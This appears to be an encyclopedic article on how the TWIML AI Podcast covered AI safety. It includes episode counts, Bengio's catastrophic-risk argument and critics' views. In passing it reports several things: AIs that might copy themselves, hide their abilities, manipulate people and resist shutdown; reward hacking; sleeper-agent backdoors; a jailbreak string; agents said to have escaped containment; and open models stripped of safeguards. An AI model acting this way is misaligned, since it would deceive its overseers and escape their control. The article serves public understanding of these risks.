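# AI safety and catastrophic risk on the TWIML AI Podcast

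## The podcast and how much of it is about AI safety

The TWIML AI Podcast is an interview show about machine learning and artificial intelligence (AI). Sam Charrington, a technology industry analyst, launched it in mid-2016 as This Week in Machine Learning & AI, hence the initials, and still hosts it. TWIML says the show passed seven million downloads in about three years. According to Charrington's profile on the site, TWIML's *Sam Charrington*, the total is nearly ten million and he has interviewed more than 400 experts.

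Charrington's background is in market research. He founded CloudPulse Strategies, an industry research firm, and his own work concerns the business and consumer uses of AI. In *The TWIML & AI CEO’s Guide to Machine Learning and AI*, an episode of the investment firm Georgian's podcast, he drew on the about 150 interviews he had done by then to discuss how mature large companies' use of AI was and why trust and bias were becoming more important to them.

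The show is aimed at researchers, data scientists, engineers and technically minded business leaders. Shani Murray, writing for the University of California, Irvine, described it as "targeted at experts" and warned that one of its interviews was not a layman's introduction to the subject. A typical episode has one guest and covers one body of work. The average length grew from about 45 minutes in 2023 to an hour in 2025. Charrington also groups episodes into series. TWIML lists about seventy since 2017, and most follow research conferences such as NeurIPS or corporate events such as Amazon's re:Invent. "Trust in AI" and "Differential Privacy", both from 2018, are about as close as any series title comes to safety.

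AI safety here means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of control. Part of that work is alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs, and interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of a society or more. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Arguments about these risks usually concern systems more capable than today's, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would clearly exceed them.

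### ChatGPT as guest and as host

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Charrington published an "interview" with ChatGPT eight days later. According to his show notes in TWIML's *Exploring Large Language Models with ChatGPT* (2022), the conversation covered the background and capabilities of LLMs, how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, open technical problems, and the risks of misuse. Charrington pasted ChatGPT's text into Synthesia, a tool for making training and marketing videos, to give it a voice and a face. He wrote that most of the dialogue was a first attempt that he had not crafted by hand.

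Charrington cautioned that some researchers object to presenting AI as if it were human, because doing so encourages false beliefs about what it is and what it can do. He went ahead anyway, saying his listeners were sophisticated enough to know that ChatGPT is a mathematical model that is good at predicting words.

On 26 December, in TWIML's *Will ChatGPT take my job?* (2022), he had one copy of ChatGPT write the interviewer's questions and another write the answers, and he added his own commentary in between. At the end he discussed whether the system could replace him as host and invited listeners to judge for themselves. The notes present the episode as a light experiment on a common worry, "whether sincerely or cloaked in jest". The dangers raised in the show's first month with ChatGPT were therefore misuse and lost work. Neither set of notes mentions loss of control, though notes this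 short could easily omit a passing exchange.

On 23 January 2023, Charrington had a longer and more technical discussion with Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at Irvine, about the year's prospects for language research. Singh said one highlight had been ChatGPT's "potential concerns" and its marketing's failure to explain how it works. He wanted users to understand what such a system can do and, "more importantly, what it cannot do".

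### The two open letters of 2023

The wider argument about catastrophe became front-page news that spring. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI development could continue. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check compliance. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to identify AI-made content, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

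They asked whether people should let machines flood the information system with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. This mix of familiar and extreme concerns helps explain the range of people who signed. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, named Musk and Wozniak along with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The signature count on the institute's site later passed 31,000.

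Kahn immediately pointed out two practical gaps in the letter, which did not define a model's "power" or include a method of verification. Andrew Ng, another well-known figure in deep learning, called the proposal "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected instead that the letter fed exaggerated beliefs about AI and drew attention away from harms already occurring. Narayanan was later a guest on the podcast, in October 2024.

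The second letter was a single sentence. In Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose a pause, a regulator or any other measure. According to Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the letter was kept short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern.

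It also made the text easier for companies to accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. No leader of Meta signed. Bengio and Mostaque signed both documents, and Mostaque had been on the podcast the previous December, four days after the ChatGPT interview.

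Charrington's episode titles hardly reflected the pause letter or the extinction statement. In the weeks after the letter, he published interviews on generative AI for phones and other devices and on the open-source company Hugging Face, and then, on 17 April, one with the researcher Ben Goertzel on whether LLMs are a path to AGI. The first three episodes after the extinction statement were about simulated human behaviour, image models on small devices and a new programming language. Bengio appeared in November, more than five months after the statement.

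### Counting the episodes

The show published 185 episodes from #602 (5 December 2022) to #786 (24 November 2026). Three of their titles contain "safety", two contain "superintelligence" and one contains "AGI". "Catastrophic" appears only in the title of the Bengio interview, and no title contains "alignment" or "existential". By comparison, 28 titles contain "agent", "agents" or "agentic", words used for programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

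Running time is a better measure than a word search, and the three full years from 2023 to 2025 are the cleanest period to use. The directory listings mislabel minutes as hours, so an episode of 63 minutes 18 seconds appears as "63 hours 18 mins". TWIML's own player shows the correct lengths. For example, the directory lists the interview with Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, at 94 hours, but it lasts 93 minutes in the player.

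With that corrected, TWIML's listing for 2023 has 55 episodes totaling 2,498 minutes. Its later listing adds 49 episodes and 2,596 minutes for 2024, and 46 episodes and 2,787 minutes for 2025, bringing the total to 150 episodes and 7,881 minutes, or about 131 hours. The table below sorts the episodes by title alone. Each episode and all its minutes count toward the first group that fits. Figures are rounded.

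| Group | What the title must concern | Episodes | Minutes | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI or catastrophic risk | AGI, superintelligence or catastrophe | 4 | 234 | 3.0% |
| Technical safety and security | Making a model safe or secure, attacks on it, or tracing what happens inside it | 9 | 528 | 6.7% |
| Social harms, hype and governance | Bias, social effects, rules and oversight, or exaggerated claims | 9 | 368 | 4.7% |
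| Engineering, research and applications | Everything else | 128 | 6,752 | 85.7% |

The four episodes in the top row are interviews with Goertzel, Bengio, Tim Rocktäschel (on whether superintelligence is imminent) and Christian Szegedy (on "verifiable superintelligence"). The technical safety episodes are two interviews with the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and one each with Shreya Rajpal, Peter Hase, Jonas Geiping, Sarah Bird, Lucas García, Sebastian Gehrmann and Ameisen. The social group has two interviews with Michael Kearns and one each with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Marti Hearst, Alice Xiang, Alex Hanna, Sayash Kapoor, Peter van der Putten and Narayanan.

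A stricter reader might leave out Szegedy, whose main subject is formal mathematics; García, whose episode title refers to safety-critical systems and could describe ordinary engineering; and Hase, who discussed locating and editing the knowledge stored in a model. Without them, the three safety-related groups would make up 12% of the time instead of 14%.

A more generous reader would add up to twelve episodes:

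- To the superhuman group, Anna Ivanova on whether ChatGPT "thinks".
- To technical safety, Tom Goldstein on watermarks, Su-In Lee on explainable AI in medicine, Ben Zhao on data poisoning as a defence against generative AI, Dan Friedman on models that people can read as programs, Byron Cook on preventing false outputs, Patricia Thaine on privacy, and Nidhi Rastogi on LLMs in cyber defence.
- To social harms, Sara Hooker on the "values divide", Prem Natarajan on access, Sasha Luccioni on energy use, and Sanmi Koyejo on whether the sudden new abilities of LLMs are an illusion.

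The case for counting Goldstein's interview is fairly strong, since the pause letter called for watermarking. Counting all twelve raises the three groups' combined share to 22%. Interviews on superhuman AI or catastrophe make up only 2.1% to 3.5%, depending on how they are counted.

The three groups took up 17% of the running time in 2023, 19% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The share also fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025 under the generous sorting rule, from 28% to 12%, and under the strict one, from 14% to 5%. Social harms account for much of the fall, with six episodes in 2023, three in 2024 and none in 2025. Judging by their titles, only one of the 27 episodes from 2026 up to late November meets the table's rule for any safety-related group. It is #770, which TWIML lists as "Why AI Agents Break the GenAI Security Model".

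### What the titles leave out

Safety often comes up in interviews whose titles name another subject, and the show notes give some idea of how often. The notes for #761, an interview with Yejin Choi about small language models, include "pluralistic alignment", the aim of making AI reflect humanity's differing norms and values. The notes for #749, on private and decentralised AI, include Illia Polosukhin's proposal to train models in the open so that nobody can hide biases or "sleeper agents" in them. A sleeper agent here is a model with harmful behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it. Under the table's rule, both titles belong in engineering and research.

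Richard Socher's interview of 3 November 2026 is an even clearer example. Its title is about whether AI can invent or merely help scientists work faster. According to TWIML's notes, he and Charrington also discussed AI that improves AI, the problems reward hacking causes (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), and whether commercial incentives can keep increasingly capable systems aligned. These are central questions in AI safety, but a search of the episode titles would not find them.

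The table therefore understates how often guests talked about safety, and the notes, at a paragraph each, are too short to show by how much. It may also overstate the time spent on safety, because it counts every minute of a "safety" episode. It reliably measures how often Charrington made safety the headline.

The show's website has a similar emphasis. A saved copy of TWIML's topic list has twenty headings, including "Responsible AI", "Privacy & Security" and "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". Quantum machine learning and neuroscience have their own headings, but AI safety and alignment do not. Another copy, from a page whose newest episode is #746 (September 2025), also has no heading for AI safety or alignment.

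## Guests who expect superhuman AI: Bengio's warning and more hopeful views

Ben Goertzel, chief executive of the AI company SingularityNET and an enthusiast for superhuman AI, was the first guest to discuss it after the pause letter. He talked to Charrington about AGI less than four weeks after the letter's date. Yoshua Bengio's warning on the podcast did not come until 6 November 2023, after he had testified to the US Senate and written several essays on the danger.

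TWIML's notes for these interviews, and for later ones on superhuman AI and the pace of progress, summarize the topics and sometimes a guest's opinion, but they leave out Charrington's questions and any challenge he made to the answers. Most of the guests' detailed reasoning here comes from what they wrote or said elsewhere.

### Bengio on the show

In the TWIML AI Podcast episode *AI Sentience, Agency and Catastrophic Risk with Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio talked about people using AI to manipulate others, spread disinformation and concentrate power further. He and Charrington also discussed the risks of AI that reaches human-level competence in enough areas. Propagandists can misuse AI that only follows instructions, but a system as capable as people in many fields might do harm that nobody told it to do.

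The notes describe agency and sentience as hard to define. Sentience usually means the ability to have experiences, such as pain, and agency means acting to achieve goals. Bengio's public argument in 2023 depended on agency. On The New Yorker Radio Hour that year, David Remnick asked him about an AI that became "a sentient creature" and broke free of human control. Bengio thought this was unlikely with the systems of the time but "a real risk" in the future, and he explained the risk without mentioning feelings. His example was Auto-GPT, a program that let ChatGPT take a goal from a user and set its own sub-goals. He said the result could be catastrophic if something smarter than people worked that way.

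The remedies he discussed with Charrington were safety guardrails, spending on national security protections and countermeasures, "governance-driven" AI systems, and bans on systems whose safety is uncertain. The bans are the most demanding of the four, because developers would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

The episode's reading list includes both 2023 letters and two of Bengio's own pieces, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) and *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. It also links to Charrington's interview with the sociologist Alex Hanna, a critic of such warnings, from five episodes earlier.

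### What changed after 2020

Bengio had been a guest before, on 30 March 2020. The notes for *Consciousness and COVID-19 with Yoshua Bengio* (TWIML AI Podcast, 2020) cover his definition of consciousness, its relation to intelligence, a COVID-19 tracing app and using machine learning to propose drugs. They mention AI's impact on society, but not catastrophe or loss of control.

In *A quick sketch of consciousness*, a listener named Flint praised how Bengio connected deep learning with causal inference and with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, quick intuition (system 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (system 2). The reading lists for both of Bengio's episodes include his lecture on taking deep learning from system 1 to system 2. In 2020 this was a research goal, but by 2023 he thought system 2 abilities were most of what separated ChatGPT from superhuman AI, so he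 was now worried in part that his own line of research would succeed.

ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to it and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), which is also on the show's reading list, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his science and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI.

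### Bengio's written argument

Bengio published the FAQ in June 2023 as a dialogue in which a worried researcher answers a sceptic's 23 questions. The podcast's notes do not show how much of it he repeated to Charrington. He calls an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" if it would also pose a significant threat to humanity if it had the wrong goals. He counts both mass death and severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophes.

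Before the questions, he asks readers to put a probability on four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- **A:** Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal whose achievement would be catastrophic.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
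- **D:** Even if A and either B or C happen, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Bengio gives no figures for the four statements, but as an illustration, a reader who puts A at 50%, B and C at 20% each and D at 90% gets a total of 1.8%. This reader trusts society's defences a good deal, but the total is still above the 1% chance of "something going really, really bad" that Bengio rejected as unacceptable in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

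His case for A begins with the view that brains are biological machines and that there is no evidence that we can't build a machine at least as intelligent. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he cut his estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive from 20–100 years away to 5–20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 95% confidence. He concedes that fundamental pieces are missing and that an unseen obstacle may lie ahead. But companies were spending billions to find those pieces, and computers have the advantage that many machines can learn in parallel and exchange trillions of model parameters, while people share only a few bits per second through language.

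B requires only a few malicious or reckless users. Anyone can download software or type an instruction, whereas nuclear material is hard to get. Bengio cites Chaos-GPT, a 2023 joke project that showed how easily someone could tell an AI agent to destroy humanity.

C can happen even if everyone means well. Developers have to turn their intentions into an objective a machine can pursue, and a measure that looked sensible often stops being a good one when a powerful system optimises for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Bengio compares it to companies finding loopholes in the law. Staying in operation and gaining power are also useful for almost any goal, so an AI might pursue them without being asked. Understanding what people want would not make it act accordingly. In a written statement to a US Senate forum a month after the podcast, Bengio noted that researchers had found a string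 of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons.

Bengio doubts that society's defences would stop a superhuman AI, because they were designed to stop people. An AI could copy itself, hide its growing abilities, or pay and manipulate humans to act for it. People who depended on its services might resist switching it off. Other AI systems could help with defence, but Bengio thinks they would probably have to be made safe first.

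The argument is strongest on B, because it would be surprising if millions of people could use such a system and none tried to do something terrible with it. It is weaker on A and D, where Bengio gives good reasons for uncertainty but little basis for any particular number. He answers that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution when the possible loss includes human extinction. He also distinguishes unlikely scenarios from plausible ones whose details are unclear, and thinks people should investigate the plausible ones instead of dismissing them.

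The chances of B and C both depend on how many people have access, so Bengio would restrict access to any superhuman AI that is not demonstrably safe. He would not open-source the code and parameters of potentially dangerous general systems. Ideally, neutral international organisations would develop them, modelled on a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Because this could itself concentrate power, one of the dangers he warns about, he proposes democratic control, a broad group of decision-makers and a wide distribution of the profits. These safeguards would require international cooperation, which he admits has a discouraging record on global risks.

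By 2026 Bengio was warning that people had begun to lose control of AI. In September he told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks in violation of their instructions, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026). LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

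Bengio's research now centres on an AI that answers questions truthfully but has no goals, an idea already in the FAQ. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a 2026 conference talk, he proposed using such a system to block dangerous inputs to and outputs from AI agents. The FAQ also includes an important objection to relying on a safe question-answerer alone, which is that someone could easily turn it into an agent by writing a program around it.

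### Goertzel and decentralised AGI

Goertzel wants AGI to spread the way the internet and Linux did, according to TWIML AI Podcast's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023). Nobody owns the internet, and anyone can inspect and change the code of Linux, a free operating system. If AGI developed similarly, no single company or government could easily keep the power of AGI for itself. This addresses the danger of concentrated power more directly than Bengio's answer does, since it does not depend on a central authority behaving well.

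Goertzel has also argued for this elsewhere. Koetsier discussed decentralised ownership with him in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, again with the internet as the comparison. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira calls Goertzel's position "decentralized acceleration" and questions him about his optimism that superintelligence will benefit humanity.

Bengio partly agrees with this case, writing in the FAQ that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help to contain a rogue one, provided they are of comparable intelligence. He worries most about a discovery that suddenly puts one system far ahead of the others. Goertzel himself discussed how AGI would trigger superintelligence in SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel*. If that happened quickly, the first group to reach AGI might gain a lead that no decentralised network could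 match. Open release is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy of a dangerous program.

The two men also differ over how to build such a system. Bengio thought the missing abilities might come from adding deliberate reasoning to large neural networks. Goertzel and Charrington discussed the limits of LLMs and the possibility of combining them with other methods. Goertzel's project, OpenCog Hyperon, is a framework for developing AGI, and his research links neural networks with symbolic logic and programs that evolve.

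### Szegedy and machine-checked reasoning

Christian Szegedy's interview of 2 September 2025 was about a way to show that an AI's reasoning is correct. Szegedy, then chief scientist at Morph Labs, had helped discover adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. According to TWIML AI Podcast's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasted the informal reasoning of LLMs, which is open to error and subversion, with reasoning that a computer can check. Autoformalisation uses AI to translate ordinary mathematics into the strict logical language that such checking requires.

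This approach appeals for safety because people need not trust the AI that wrote a proof. A separate program checks every step and should reject a false argument, however persuasive. In *AI for automating mathematics*, Szegedy also presents the automatic translation of existing mathematics as a promising direction for both mathematical knowledge and AI safety. On the podcast he went further, saying that the checked proofs could help train models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

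But a proof checker can confirm only that a program meets its formal specification, not that the specification captures what people wanted. This limit matters less in mathematics than in systems that act in the world. Bengio notes in the FAQ that nobody has worked out how to specify constraints for them such as avoiding harm to humans. Szegedy's method is a strong defence against faulty reasoning, but it would need other safeguards alongside it to stop a system from reasoning correctly towards a bad goal.

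### Self-improvement and the pace of progress

Bengio fears a sudden leap in AI, but he writes in the FAQ that people and institutions will have a chance to adapt if it improves slowly enough. Greg Burnham, who leads research on AI capabilities at Epoch AI, discussed the evidence on the speed of progress with Charrington on 29 September 2026. According to TWIML, their subjects included why capabilities have improved surprisingly steadily from one generation of models to the next.

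That is some evidence against a sudden leap, though steady progress can still be fast. On Epoch AI's own podcast in January 2026, Burnham and a colleague asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include a question about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. By September, TWIML's notes listed Navier-Stokes among the research problems that AI had helped to solve. Burnham and Charrington also discussed models' continuing weaknesses in open-ended work, learning from experience and spotting promising new lines of research.

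Tim Rocktäschel, then at Google DeepMind and University College London, works on these abilities. In October 2024, he and Charrington discussed whether superintelligence is attainable and how to get there. According to TWIML AI Podcast's *Is Artificial Superintelligence Imminent?* (2024), he stressed open-endedness, a system's capacity to keep producing new things without stopping at a fixed goal. Evolution is the usual model for this. One of his projects, Promptbreeder, applies the idea to the instructions people give an LLM. The system varies the instructions, tests the results, keeps the better ones, and improves its own method of making variations.

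Some of the research on the episode's reading list could help people supervise stronger systems. In one project, two LLMs argue for different answers to help a less informed judge pick the true one. Another, Rainbow Teaming, automatically generates a wide range of hostile prompts to expose a model's weaknesses. The notes do not include Rocktäschel's answer to the question in the title. He later co-founded Recursive, according to a 2026 talk by Richard Socher, the company's head, which Conffab transcribed. TWIML AI Podcast's *Richard Socher* describes the company as building "self-improving superintelligence".

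Socher hopes for a "Eureka machine" that will eventually "invent pretty much all future inventions for humanity", as he put it in the same talk, according to AI Engineer's transcript. He is inspired by evolution, which produced remarkable inventions, and wants to imitate it by automating research. On Charrington's show in November 2026, he started with AI that improves AI and then considered biology, chemistry and physics. That order makes practical sense given the emphasis on fast verification in TWIML's notes. A computer can test a faster piece of code for a graphics chip almost at once, while a new drug may need years of trials.

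Quick tests also make reward hacking easier to miss. If the score depends only on speed, a program might score well by skipping part of the calculation. A person may notice one such trick, but a system that runs thousands of experiments and builds on the best results could carry it into later versions. This is a small-scale version of Bengio's worry about imperfect objectives, and Socher has a commercial reason to solve it because false improvements are worthless to his company.

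The notes do not record whether Socher thinks commercial incentives are enough to keep such systems aligned. Customers have good reason to abandon a product that ignores their instructions, but less reason to abandon one that serves them well and harms somebody else. On The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, Bengio compared companies to misaligned AI, saying that they pursue profit within the law and that society needs regulation to bring them back into line with the public interest.

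## Guests who stress present harms and doubt the claims made for AI

Alex Hanna shares Bengio's distrust of corporate incentives, but she thinks warnings about all-powerful AI help companies sell it. She directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Charrington released his interview with her on 2 October 2023, five weeks before Bengio's.

According to the notes for the TWIML AI Podcast's *Pushing Back on AI Hype with Alex Hanna* (2023), Hanna described how the hype cycle started, which uses of AI concern her and what drives people to commercialise the tools so quickly. She also wanted robust ways to evaluate the tools and reduce their risks. The notes contain no more of her reasoning, but she explained it further elsewhere. In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), she said that faith in AI rests on the huge sums of money going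 into the field. Two years later, in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she added fear of missing out, saying that managers worry that competitors will overtake them and teachers worry that they are failing to prepare their students.

The episode's reading list includes reports of AI-generated mushroom-foraging books sold on Amazon and of an eating disorders chatbot that gave dieting advice. Hanna told Hendrix that the National Eating Disorders hotline had laid off its newly unionised staff in favour of the chatbot. This case combines most of her concerns, since an employer replaced workers with a product that wasn't ready and put vulnerable callers at risk. A trial with realistic callers might well have exposed the problem before launch.

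DAIR's own research is smaller in scale. Hanna and Charrington discussed DAIR fellow Asmelash Teka Hadgu's work on machine translation and speech recognition for Amharic and Tigrinya, languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea with little training data. They also discussed a study of the values built into computer vision datasets.

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, discussed neglected languages two weeks later in *Multilingual LLMs and the Values Divide in AI with Sara Hooker* (2023). Her interview only partly belongs with Hanna's, because most of it is about how to build multilingual models. Hooker wanted "grounded conversations" about risk, which fits either Hanna's view or Bengio's.

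### Hanna and Bender's written case

The first item on Hanna's reading list is *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an article she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender for Scientific American in August 2023. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, as well as discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also describe contractors who do traumatic work labelling toxic material so that chatbots will avoid it, and employers who lay people off and rehire them on lower pay to correct a machine's output.

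Hanna and Bender then argue that corporate laboratories use poor research to turn regulators' attention to imaginary disasters. They single out OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data. They write that nobody outside OpenAI could test this because the company would not describe the data. They want policymakers to rely on independent scholarship about existing harms.

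Their complaint about secrecy was sound, but their statement that LLMs lack "the ability to reason" is now out of date. Unsolved research problems provide the test they said was missing, because a model has no published answer to copy. By September 2026, AI had helped to solve several, as the notes for Greg Burnham's interview recorded. People can still dispute whether a model understands its answers. The harms on Hanna and Bender's list don't depend on whether it does, and some could get worse as the tools improve.

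### Earlier episodes on large models

Charrington had been airing this criticism since well before ChatGPT. On 24 March 2021, according to Podknife's *Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021), he released a 54-minute interview with Bender and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell about "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper they had written with Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI* (2021) reports that Gebru, then co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, had announced in December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper.

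According to the TWIML AI Podcast's notes, the priority was "the message of the paper itself". Charrington and his guests discussed the financial and environmental costs of ever-larger datasets, bias, and who is responsible for a system's effects. They also recommended pre-mortems, in which a team tries to work out how a project could go wrong before building it. Bengio asks for much the same foresight for more powerful systems.

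Gebru discussed the firing herself in *Daring to DAIR* on 18 April 2022. She and Charrington considered whether ethics teams at technology companies can achieve much when their employers have so much power over them. She had founded DAIR as an independent alternative. Hanna's reading list links to both of these episodes, so a listener could reach them from Bengio's episode through Hanna's.

### Sudden abilities and how researchers measure them

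Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned the narrower claim that larger language models have emergent abilities on 12 February 2024. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear unpredictably. The pause letter warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

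In the TWIML AI Podcast episode *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024), Koyejo explained how a harsh scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit sum and gets each digit right with probability p. If errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table shows what happens as p rises in equal steps.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right out of five | Chance of a fully correct answer |
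|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 100% | 5 | 100% |

Scores rise in a straight line with p if a researcher counts correct digits, but if only perfect answers count, they stay near zero until p passes 60% and then rise sharply. With only 100 test questions, the first two models would probably both score close to zero and look equally incapable.

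In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in real models. The apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared when they gave partial credit, and with more test questions they found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by scoring them more harshly.

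They did not claim that real jumps are impossible. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*) that some remain even with continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviewed later research and reached a similar conclusion. Wei replied in Quanta that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The same is true of many dangerous tasks. A computer attack that is 80% correct may do nothing, so defenders care about the all-or-nothing score. Partial scores are still useful as an early warning if researchers know which ones to watch.

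### What an open model adds

Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, discussed the release of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model. In *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor*, released on 11 March 2024, he and Charrington went through a framework for judging such releases and applied it to biological weapons and to sexual images made without the subject's consent.

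The central idea is added, or marginal, risk. Suppose ten in every thousand would-be attackers could complete some step towards a weapon with a search engine, and eleven could do it with an open model. The model is then responsible for one extra attacker in every thousand. A chatbot's alarming answer is weak evidence of added risk if a library holds the same information. Comparing a model with a search engine shows whether the technology is dangerous at all. Open models can also be compared with closed ones, which people can use only through a company's service, to see whether openness makes the danger worse. Rishi Bommasani, one of Kapoor's co-authors, told Tech Brew (2024) about a paper that made this second comparison.

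Open models do seem to make the problem of abusive images worse. People can run an open image model offline on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that offenders favour open models for making child sexual abuse images for this reason. He also found about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly altered to remove safeguards.

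Kapoor's test has a weakness when releases come quickly. Each open model becomes part of what is already available, so every release in a long series could add little danger while the total grows a lot. The test's results also go out of date. Casper said in November 2025 that open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, so reassuring findings about the models of early 2024 are weak evidence about current ones.

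### Agents that fail one time in ten

Kapoor's Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan came on the show on 7 October 2024 to discuss AI agents. According to TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Agents* (2024), he described a gap between what an agent can do (capability) and what it does every time (reliability). One Cerebral's *AI Agents*, a newsletter summary of the interview, quotes him as calling an agent "a useless product" if it sends one food order in ten to the wrong address.

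The arithmetic is the same as Koyejo's. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time will finish the task correctly only about 90% of the time. If it improves to 99.9% a step, it will fail about once in a hundred tasks. A small technical gain can therefore turn a useless product into a good one, so judgements like Narayanan's become outdated quickly. Agents can now do much software work that they couldn't do in 2024. But the escapes and cyberattacks that Bengio described to the UN in 2026 were far worse failures than a lost dinner, and reliability matters more as agents become more powerful.

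Narayanan also discussed verifiers, which check an agent's work, and his book *AI Snake Oil*, which collects exaggerated claims and failed products. The notes mention that he shared his views on catastrophic risk but don't describe them.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hanna and Bender accuse people who fear extinction, as well as companies, of creating a distraction. Bender told KQED that "doomers" and "boosters" hold nearly the same position, since both believe powerful AI is imminent and inevitable and disagree only about the outcome.

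Bengio told Obsolete that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one and that good regulation helps with all kinds of risk. For example, outside audits and legal liability, both proposed in the pause letter, could protect a job applicant from a biased system as well as the public from a dangerous one.

The best experimental evidence supports his view. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as concerned about its current problems. However, it is easier for a person to worry about both than for a legislature to find time for bills on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, treats the effect of such warnings on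 funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

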